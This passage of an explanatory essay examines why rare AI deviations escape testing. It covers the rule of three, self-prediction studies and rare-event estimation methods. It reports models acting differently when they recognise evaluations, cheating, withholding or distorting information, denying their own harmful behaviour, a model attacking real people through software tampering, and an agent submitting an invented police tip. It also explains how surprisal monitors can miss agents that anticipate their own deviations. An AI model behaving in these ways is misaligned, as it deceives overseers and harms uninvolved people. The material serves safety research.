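$$(1-\varepsilon)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no events, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce no events less than 5% of the time. For the delivery company, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 30,000 deviations in deployment.

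Getting the limit down to one in a million takes 3 million clean trips. For a limit of one in 100 million, or one expected deviation in the whole deployment, the company would need 300 million clean trips, three times as many as it plans to make. Aviation has the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a target from the US aviation regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by the rule of three that this target had been met would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

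The rule also makes assumptions that are easy to break. It assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 trips are 100 routes driven 100 times each, and roadworks depend on the route, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the limit is closer to 3%. The rule also assumes that someone notices each deviation, and that the trigger comes up as often in the test as in deployment. If the odd signs are ten times rarer on the company's test routes because those routes avoid most roadworks, the limit for deployment is ten times higher.

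### Why an agent and its predictor agree

Several quite different histories can lead to the same agreement between an agent and its predictor, so a self-predictability score may give an overseer no more information than a simple count of trips. This holds even though the two often train together and the predictor has had access to the agent's internal workings.

Suppose three vans have equally good scores. Joint training made the Simple van's behaviour more regular and removed whatever could have made it react to the odd signs. The Informed van's training happened to include the signs. It still drives through the barrier when it sees them, but its predictor has learned to expect that. The Untried van and its predictor have never encountered the signs, so nobody knows what either will do. The signs are absent from 99 tests out of 100, and in those tests the scores don't distinguish the three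 vans.

Someone who already suspected the signs could test them in a simulator. The Simple van would carry on with low surprisal. The Informed van would crash, also with low surprisal, because it would have predicted the crash. The Untried van is the hardest to judge. If its predictor uses the same internal code as its policy, both may mistake the signs for a lane shift and so agree with each other.

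An overseer can separately measure whether the network itself became simpler, as Premakumar et al. did with their classifiers. This measurement would be better evidence than the self-predictability score, although a simpler network can still contain a short harmful rule.

A frozen outside predictor, trained separately and then left unchanged, is less likely to share the van's mistakes. If it learned from human drivers who stop at barriers, it will assign the crash a low probability even when the van's own predictor assigns it a high one. Freezing the predictor also keeps the standard of comparison fixed. Suppose a software update makes a van alternate between its two roads by date. A self-predictor that keeps training soon learns the pattern, and its average surprisal returns to zero, but a predictor frozen before the update continues to detect the change.

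The outside predictor also has disadvantages. It has no access to the van's plans, so it will flag many harmless actions as unexpected, and whoever follows up its alarms will spend most of their time on those. If developers start training the van to match its predictions, the predictor becomes a reference policy, and the van can learn to exploit its errors.

### Asking a language model about itself

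Language models can describe their own behaviour, so an overseer can at least ask them about situations that no test has covered. Blandfort and Pawar ran the fine-tuning experiment discussed earlier as part of a larger study of whether such descriptions are about the particular model that gives them.

Blandfort and Pawar used nine public evaluations, covering behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (getting a high mark without doing the task properly). The 12 model entries came from six laboratories and comprised six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, each of the three run with and without reasoning. Every evaluation was divided into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the model predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They measured these rates,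 asked each model to predict its own, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation.

The controls matter most because a model could predict itself fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants generally behave. The researchers therefore also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and gave the same records to another model.

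| Information given | Correlation when the model predicts itself | Correlation for the control |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 (same question about AI agents in general) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |

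The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a question that didn't refer to the model itself had no detectable effect. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking any model for a prediction, gave 0.53.

On some evaluations, models may predict themselves poorly because they all behave alike, which leaves nothing for self-knowledge to add. For example, models largely find the same exam subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation there was specific to a model. But self-prediction was also poor on evaluations of whether agents follow company policies, where as much as 97% of the reliable variation was model-specific. The study detected no advantage for frontier models over small ones, although its margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

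Models' predictions about themselves differed in one way from their predictions about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Seeing the exact items reduced the gap to 9 points. On PropensityBench, a benchmark of misuse under pressure, models put their own rates 42 points below the measured ones, mostly by denying the behaviour altogether. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% sycophancy for every exam subject. If models deny harmful behaviour whether or not they engage in it, a denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the overseer learns almost nothing from it.

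Training models on records of their own behaviour taught them narrow skills. Models trained on rates across conditions got better at stating such rates, but no better at predicting them from the exact items. Models trained on single prompts got better at simulating single responses, but no better at describing their general tendencies. Fine-tuning also changes the behaviour, so an overseer who uses it has to measure the behaviour again afterwards, and that measurement is probably more useful than the prediction.

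Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, suggests a partial remedy, which is to generate the training targets from the model's current weights at every stage. Stale targets describe a state the model is no longer in, so it can only learn to infer the answer from the surrounding text, as an outsider would. Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing, such as which of a network's specialised components handled a given word, or how uncertain the next word was. The models learned to do this without losing ability elsewhere. Unlike a model's account of its motives, these reports can be checked exactly against the computation. But a model that can report which component handled a word may still be unable to predict what it would do in a rare situation.

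### More favourable results

Other researchers have found signs of real self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of task whose answers depend on the model's own habits. In one, a model had to name the word it would write at a given position, up to the tenth, in its reply without writing the reply first. Most of the listed models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. In another, a model had to predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma if it were allowed to reason at length. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

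Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 dilemmas and compared its immediate answer with its prediction of what it would decide after thinking. The prediction was much closer to the decisions it later reached. They take this as evidence that the model has some access to its long-run behaviour without having to do the thinking first. They also trained a small model to start its replies to certain prompts with particular words. It then predicted its first word more accurately when asked, though they had not trained it on those questions.

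These findings can be consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's. Both prediction tasks above concern one prompt at a time, and the information that determines the answer may already be present while the network processes that prompt. A rate across hundreds of situations, however, isn't stored in any one place. Geiping's survey of the field also lists studies on both sides, and a recurring objection is that an outside observer with enough information could have produced the same self-reports.

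None of these studies tested rare events, and their designs almost necessarily exclude them. Naphade and colleagues kept only dilemmas that split the judges and averaged each model's choices over ten runs, which can't distinguish a choice with probability zero from one with probability 1%. Blandfort and Pawar dropped cases in which behaviour hardly varied, because there was no ordering to predict. This excluded several frontier models from the agentic evaluations. A model that misbehaved once in a million trajectories would have looked constant and been excluded too.

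A model might be able to predict its own rare deviations if someone described the trigger to it. These predictions would be valuable because sampling can't reach such deviations. But an overseer would have to trust the predictions without being able to check them by sampling, and models have a poor record of predicting even the behaviour that people can sample.

### When the agent recognises the test

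The rule of three and any average score apply to deployment only if the tests resemble it. An agent that can tell a test from deployment may behave differently in each, even if the test copies the roads and signs of deployment perfectly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that oversight relies on are weakening, and the technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators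 were reading it.

If the vans recognised 96% of their test trips and never deviated on those trips, only 400 of the 10,000 trips would be evidence about deployment. The likelihood ratio against a one-in-a-million deviation would fall from 1.01 to 1.0004, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.75% on the deviation rate, or up to 750,000 deviations in 100 million trips. This is the worst case, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently.

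How often models act on awareness of being tested is harder to establish. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model scored how far this awareness had shaped Mythos's behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate an effect on a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how large the effects were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

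*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

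Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they respected them 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, they respected them 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

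OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that estimates can be too high or too low when a model recognises a test. It also notes that models that did better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But a ranking doesn't help much with rare deviations, because an overseer needs to know whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion.

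The same study found that models mistook real use for a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases, so the belief that nothing is real can be a trigger state in deployment. Something similar happened during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, by tampering with software that others might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who asked the model about the harm would have got a correct answer, but would have been wrong to predict from it that the model wouldn't attack.

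A self-predictability score can't detect an agent that behaves carefully only when it recognises a test. Its predictor can use the same cues to forecast careful behaviour in tests and careless behaviour in deployment. If both forecasts are accurate, average surprisal stays low in both settings.

Better training doesn't remove the problem either. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained a model called o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The share of tests in which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have improved partly by getting better at recognising tests. Even if the 0.4% rate held outside the tests, the model would withhold or distort information in about 400,000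 of every 100 million trajectories.

### Finding out afterwards

In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions that its models had taken on live websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted an invented sighting through the Philadelphia police's tip form. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the form on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September.

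Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If so, an alarm based on surprisal might well have missed it, because the agent had also been filling in forms with plausible text on other pages, and only the page made this instance serious.

Searching for rare incidents also takes a lot of data. For an earlier investigation, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. All four occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and in one of them, a setting that should have kept the model offline was wrong. An average rate of one in 120 million would be misleading, because the rate was effectively zero in most places and much higher in a few.

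### A scorecard that leaves safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they designed a scorecard to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their ability. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The scorecard has 12 measures in four groups. They applied it to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly even as the models became much more capable.

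The overall score gives equal weight to three of the groups: consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faults and rewordings. Predictability here is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success, not whether its behaviour has low surprisal. The scorecard measures predictability by the squared difference between confidence and success.

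Safety has its own score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. A violation could be, for example, exposing personal data or deleting something without permission. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon", and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

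An average score can barely change when a rare but severe harm is eliminated. Suppose safety were one of four equally weighted groups, and an agent scored 0.9 in each of the other three but caused the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks. Eliminating that harm would raise the overall score only from 0.9225 to 0.925. Rewording a few error messages might raise it by as much.

However, the safety score is also an average. Severity has three levels, worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits the most severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the least severe violations in 4%. The scorecard reports frequency and severity separately, so a reader can distinguish these two agents. But the most severe violations count only four times as much as the least severe, and an agent that commits one of the most severe violations once in a million tasks scores 0.999999.

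A language model decides which tasks contain violations. If it wrongly flags one task in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tasks, while the expected number of real deviations is 0.01. The count of violations is therefore unreliable until someone has read the flagged transcripts.

### Using a good score

A good average score is still useful for predicting typical behaviour. A van that takes the back streets once in 100 mornings averages 0.081 bits, and someone planning the day's deliveries can safely assume it will take the ring road. Comparing scores across fleets also shows which vans will need the most attention from dispatchers.

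The score is good at detecting drift in common behaviour, provided the predictor is frozen. If that van starts taking the back streets on five mornings in 100, its average surprisal rises from 0.081 to 0.35 bits. Over 1,000 trips, chance would usually move the average by only about 0.02 bits, so the change would be obvious. But the same data would not reveal a rise in the rate of barrier crashes from one in a million to ten in a million.

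To catch single events, an overseer has to monitor the surprisal of each trajectory as it happens rather than the average. A trip that reaches 20 bits when similar trips reach 2 is worth checking, whatever the fleet's average is. This works best with an outside predictor, since the agent's own predictor may have expected the deviation and given it low surprisal. Monitoring only helps if there is time to intervene, or if detecting the first crash can prevent the other 99.

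An overseer should therefore ask for other figures alongside the score. The most basic are the number of independent trajectories and the rule-of-three limit multiplied by the size of the planned deployment. The overseer also needs to know whether the predictor trained with the agent, and how the agent scores under a predictor that didn't. For language models, developers should report how often the model appeared to recognise the test and how its behaviour differed when it did, which is roughly what cheema asks of Anthropic. A separate list should give each violation and its severity.

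It also matters how thoroughly anyone has searched for failures. OpenAI notes that some failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, and gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for them by changing tasks and watching how a model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacements for lost records. This kind of search can find a trigger that wouldn't come up in 10,000 ordinary trips, but it doesn't measure how often a failure occurs. Estimating rates too low to sample needs [methods of its own].

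An honest test report for the delivery company would give an average of 0.081 bits under a frozen predictor and no deviations in 10,000 independent trips. It would add that this result is consistent with up to 30,000 deviations in the planned deployment.

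## Can the probability of a rare deviation be estimated before it happens?

The simplest way to estimate how often the delivery vans crash is to run many trips and count the crashes. If the true rate is one in ten billion, 10,000 test trips will almost certainly contain no crashes, so the estimate will be zero. It will almost certainly also be zero if the true rate is one in 100 quintillion, which is ten billion times lower. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use these two rates to show that counting can't distinguish between probabilities far below one over the number of samples.

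The difference between two very low rates can matter later. If new rules for road signs made the trigger a billion times more common, a rate of one in ten billion would become one in ten, while a rate of one in 100 quintillion would become one in 100 billion.

Estimating the crash rate by counting crashes is slow even when some occur. With n trips and a crash rate of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes. At a rate of one crash per million trips, the company would have to drive about 100 million trips, as many as in the entire deployment.

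A better estimate requires evidence other than completed crashes. Researchers have tried using near misses, searches aimed at failures, and the network's internal workings.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model that answers a query safely once might answer it harmfully the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If 1,000 queries all get safe answers, a count of harmful answers is zero for every query. Measuring elicitation probabilities gives a different number for each query, and the largest show how close the model came to failing.

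Their method has four steps.

1. Measure each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The inner part, −ln p, is the surprisal of the harmful answer in nats, so the score rises as that surprisal falls.
2. Rank the scores. The survival function S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, so with 1,000 queries the tenth-highest score has an S of about 0.01.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
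4. For a deployment of n queries, find where the line reaches S = 1/n. This happens at ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The far tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. For the Gumbel shape, which Jones and colleagues assume, the plot of ln S against the score is nearly straight at high scores.

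If the line holds, the surprisal at the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a minimum elicitation probability of one in a million (13.8 nats), and the riskiest 0.1% have a minimum of one in a thousand (6.9 nats). The surprisal halves with each tenfold increase, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 3%, the worst in 100,000 about 18%, and the worst in a million about 42%. A test of 1,000 queries could produce this forecast without eliciting any harmful answers.

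The same line gives the share of queries above any danger level, and the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if each query carries very little risk. For example, it is 99.995% for 100 million queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in ten million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. If the 1.7 and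 the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the network gives it exactly. A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

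In another experiment, Jones and colleagues did not try to provoke the behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers use to adapt a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. When no prompt in the test had raised the chance of the bad option above 50%, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act.

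To use this method, the company would need a definition of a crash, a sample of trips from the same mix as deployment, and a graded score for each trip. The score might be the distance by which a van missed a barrier or the probability its policy gave to turning into the barrier, but it couldn't be just a record of "no crash". The company would also have to extrapolate from 10,000 trips to 100 million, a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues tested factors of up to 1,000, though they expect the method to work for larger ones.

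### Why hidden deviations make the forecast too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors in this forecast come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}=\text{rank}+\text{curvature}-\text{occupancy}+\text{remainder}$$

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few noisy points. It is positive on average for almost any settings a practitioner would choose, including ten points and a deployment 10,000 times the size of the test. The method therefore tends to overstate the danger, which fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts were too low. The bias probably arises partly because the formula divides by the slope. Noise that halves the slope doubles the extrapolated distance, but noise that raises the slope by half reduces the distance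 by only a third.

The curvature term reflects how far the real tail bends away from a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores, such as reply length and toxicity, on a million real chatbot conversations. The tails' shapes varied greatly between scores and between sample sizes, so a line that works for one kind of failure may not work for another.

The occupancy term is the one that matters for the odd signs. It makes the forecast too low when the deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of case that the test set lacks. The company's test will almost certainly miss the signs, so all ten of its highest scores will come from ordinary roads. The line then describes how ordinary near misses get worse as the fleet drives more, which can't be used to predict what the vans will do at the odd signs. The tendency to overstate danger doesn't correct this, because the size of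 the overstatement depends on the spread of the ordinary scores.

Testing more ordinary trips would estimate the line more precisely but would not correct this error. The forecast could account for the signs only if the policy responded to them gradually. If slightly odd signs made a van slightly more likely to turn, the highest scores in the test would already reflect the problem. The scores of an agent that deletes files after a certain date would not reflect the problem in advance, because its score on the day before is the same as on any earlier day.

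The forecast estimates the level that one query in n exceeds on average, not an upper limit. Even if the forecast is perfect, the worst of n queries will exceed that level about 63% of the time.

### Training a model to fail forecastably

Schwarzer and Niekum then used the forecast error as a training objective. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks at random into a small "test" set and a larger "deployment" set, fit the line to the small set, and adjusted the model to reduce the squared error on the large one.

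The forecast is usually too high, so their objective alone often made failures easier to forecast by raising the actual risk. They therefore blocked every part of an update that would raise the risk on any task, and added a penalty for losing the original behaviour.

In the password game, the system prompt of a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) contained a secret one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most user prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password. A few were much stronger attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. These were rare enough to be almost always missing from the test set, but common enough to almost always appear in deployment. On passwords the model had not trained with, forecastability training reduced the squared error of the worst-case forecast about 60-fold (about eightfold in ordinary error), or 75-fold after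 a simple correction to the fitted lines. Training the model directly to keep passwords secret reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but forecastability training changed the model's ordinary text far less.

In the gridworld, an agent had to cross an 8-by-8 board to reach a goal. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps, so the test set contained an average of 0.15 such layouts and deployment about three. The risk score was regret, which is how much less reward the agent earned than it would have on the best possible route.

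| Change from the original agent | Forecastability training | Direct training to reduce regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| Worst regret on new layouts | Divided by 3.5 | Divided by 2.6 |
| Squared forecast error | Divided by 14 | Divided by 15 |
| Squared forecast error after correcting the lines | Divided by 52 | Divided by 26 |

These are good results for small models, but a tail risk can be forecast accurately and still be large. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this in a version of the password game in which they switched off the block on rising risk. Before training, the line's forecast for the chance of a leak at the worst prompt was 35%, and the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast was much more accurate, at 97.8% against a true figure of 98.3%, but the risk itself had risen slightly.

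The method also needs examples of the rare danger. The final tests used new passwords and layouts, but the training pools contained optimised attacks and boards full of traps. To train the vans this way, the company would have to include odd signs in the training pool, but it doesn't know about them.

### Steering samples towards failure

Importance sampling makes failures common in the sample and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in deployment, and q(x) its probability under an altered distribution, the proposal. Then

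$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

Suppose the company has a simulator that shows the odd signs on half of all trips instead of one in a million. Each crash then counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths of a crash. If 5,000 of 10,000 simulated trips crash into the barrier, the estimated crash probability is one in a million per trip, with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate. Counting crashes on ordinary trips would require 10 billion trips for the same accuracy.

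The estimate can be wrong if the proposal misses some of the ways the deviation can happen, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose another trigger also has a probability of one in a million, but the simulator produces it only once in a billion trips. Nearly every run of 10,000 trips will miss this trigger, so the estimate will be half the true value. In the rare run where it does appear, that one crash counts as 1,000 crashes and the estimate jumps to 10%.

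Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. They specified eight distributions of inputs, such as random hexadecimal strings or fragments of Python code, in which each token was independent of the others. The rare event was one particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

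Two of their methods search for inputs that make the model produce the target token. The first adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raise the model's score for the target. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. The second method samples each input in proportion to its original probability times e^(score/T), where T sets how strongly the search favours high scores. The policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty has the same form, with reward in place of the score.

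Both methods work better than plain sampling. They need the exact probability of every input and a test that recognises the behaviour, but nobody has to specify the trigger in advance. A search for crashes could therefore discover the odd signs, if the simulator can produce them and something guides the search towards them. A trigger that works like a password gives no such guidance, because an input with one wrong character looks as safe as any other input without the trigger.

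Other researchers fix the query and estimate how often the model's random responses are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds the proposal by steering the model, which means changing its internal activity to make it behave less safely. With 1,000 samples per query, this gave lower errors than plain sampling, especially for rarer responses. *Iterative Unalignment* changes the model's weights for the same purpose. Neither approach looks for the query, so in the van example they would estimate how often a van crashes at the odd signs once someone had put the signs in front of it.

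### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting reaches a rare event through a chain of more likely ones. The company could run 1,000 simulated trips and keep the 100 that came closest to a barrier. It could then make 1,000 slightly changed copies of those 100, requiring each copy to come at least as close, and keep the closest 100 again. Each round keeps a tenth, so after six rounds the remaining trips represent one trip in a million. The company will have run roughly 6,000 trips, plus the copies it rejected.

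In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to text. They generate many responses at once, pause at checkpoints and sort the unfinished responses into groups. They then copy responses in groups that hold few and remove some from crowded groups. Each response carries a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that each group's total stays the same. If ten of 1,000 unfinished responses form a group with 1% of the weight, the method might replace them with 100 copies that carry 0.01% each.

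The method samples every word from the model itself, so it doesn't need a separate proposal distribution, which could be poorly chosen. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however they form the groups, so a poor choice of groups only makes it noisier.

One test of the method used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions averaged between 1.19 and 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. The reference figure is too uncertain to confirm that the estimates are as accurate as this close match suggests, because it comes from about a million plain samples with only 13 toxic stories, which gives a standard error of 28%. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself. Judged by that variation, the best version did about as well as plain sampling with twice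 as many samples, which is a modest gain.

The choice of groups matters a lot. Sorting the unfinished stories by how toxic they already were did worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show where it is going. The improvement came from sorting by the model's internal activity early on and by toxicity later. With random groups, the estimate was zero in 91% of runs.

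Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on two larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and the method's average errors were 14% to 26%, lower than those of two importance-sampling methods. But each run was limited to 1,024 samples, and that many plain samples would contain between 3 and 39 such responses, so this experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million events.

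An overseer may find it more useful that the same samples can be reused if the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which made the event nearly seven times more common. In the versions that used internal activity, estimates from the reused samples were within 2% of the reference. The importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low, because their proposals concentrated on the old definition.

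### Recombining what happens inside the network

The methods described so far need either near misses or actual failures. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that can give a positive estimate without finding an input that causes a failure.

The main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), starts by recording the network's activations, the numbers it computes just before its output, on ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that favours the rare output and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real records into n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

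Recombining the records of 10,000 test trips would give the company 100 million artificial trips. Suppose a van crashes only when the signs are very misleading and its planner is unusually slow, and each condition occurs on ten test trips but never on the same one. The artificial trips would include 10 × 10 = 100 crashes, so the company would estimate the probability of a crash at one in a million per trip, even though no van crashed in the test.

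The estimate works only if the two parts are independent. If the planner is never slow near misleading signs, the true rate is zero and the estimate is a false alarm. The parts of the failure must also appear in the sample. If the van's reaction to the odd signs produces activations unlike any in the test, no recombination will include them.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest token score, was barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the internal methods because estimating an output's probability can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen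 code, but treating the output as random gives a probability of one in 2^256.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines the two ideas by running the splitting procedure on activations. Activations are continuous, so the method can change them slightly, which is hard to do with words. The score is the gap between the target token's rating and the highest other rating, and the event occurs when the gap closes. At each level, the method keeps the activations with the best scores, copies them, and varies the copies without letting the score drop.

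The method also requires an estimate of which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to activations from real inputs. In their tuning runs, using a bell curve instead raised the median loss fivefold. The estimated probability therefore depends strongly on an assumption about the unobserved part of the distribution. Some activations that the fitted distribution allows might also not correspond to any possible text.

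They also scored the estimates differently. Wu and Hilton had used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An overseer can't make this adjustment without knowing the true probabilities.

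With q as the true probability and p as the estimate, Parulekar and Liu's loss is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+c)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The average over events weights each loss so that the same relative error counts about equally for probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. With α at 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same loss as one ten times too high. With α at 2, the loss closely matches the one Wu and Hilton used.

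The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, the splitting method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better, because its errors tend to be overestimates. Someone auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason, but someone who can handle only a few false alarms would not. The results for the rarest tokens are uncertain, because at a probability of one in a billion the "true" rate is estimated from about four occurrences. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate of safety.

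### Estimating from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the probability without sampling the network's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, describes the aim as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC calls estimates that avoid this assumption mechanistic. Fitting a line to near misses relies on the assumption, as does trusting a clean test result from an agent that can recognise tests.

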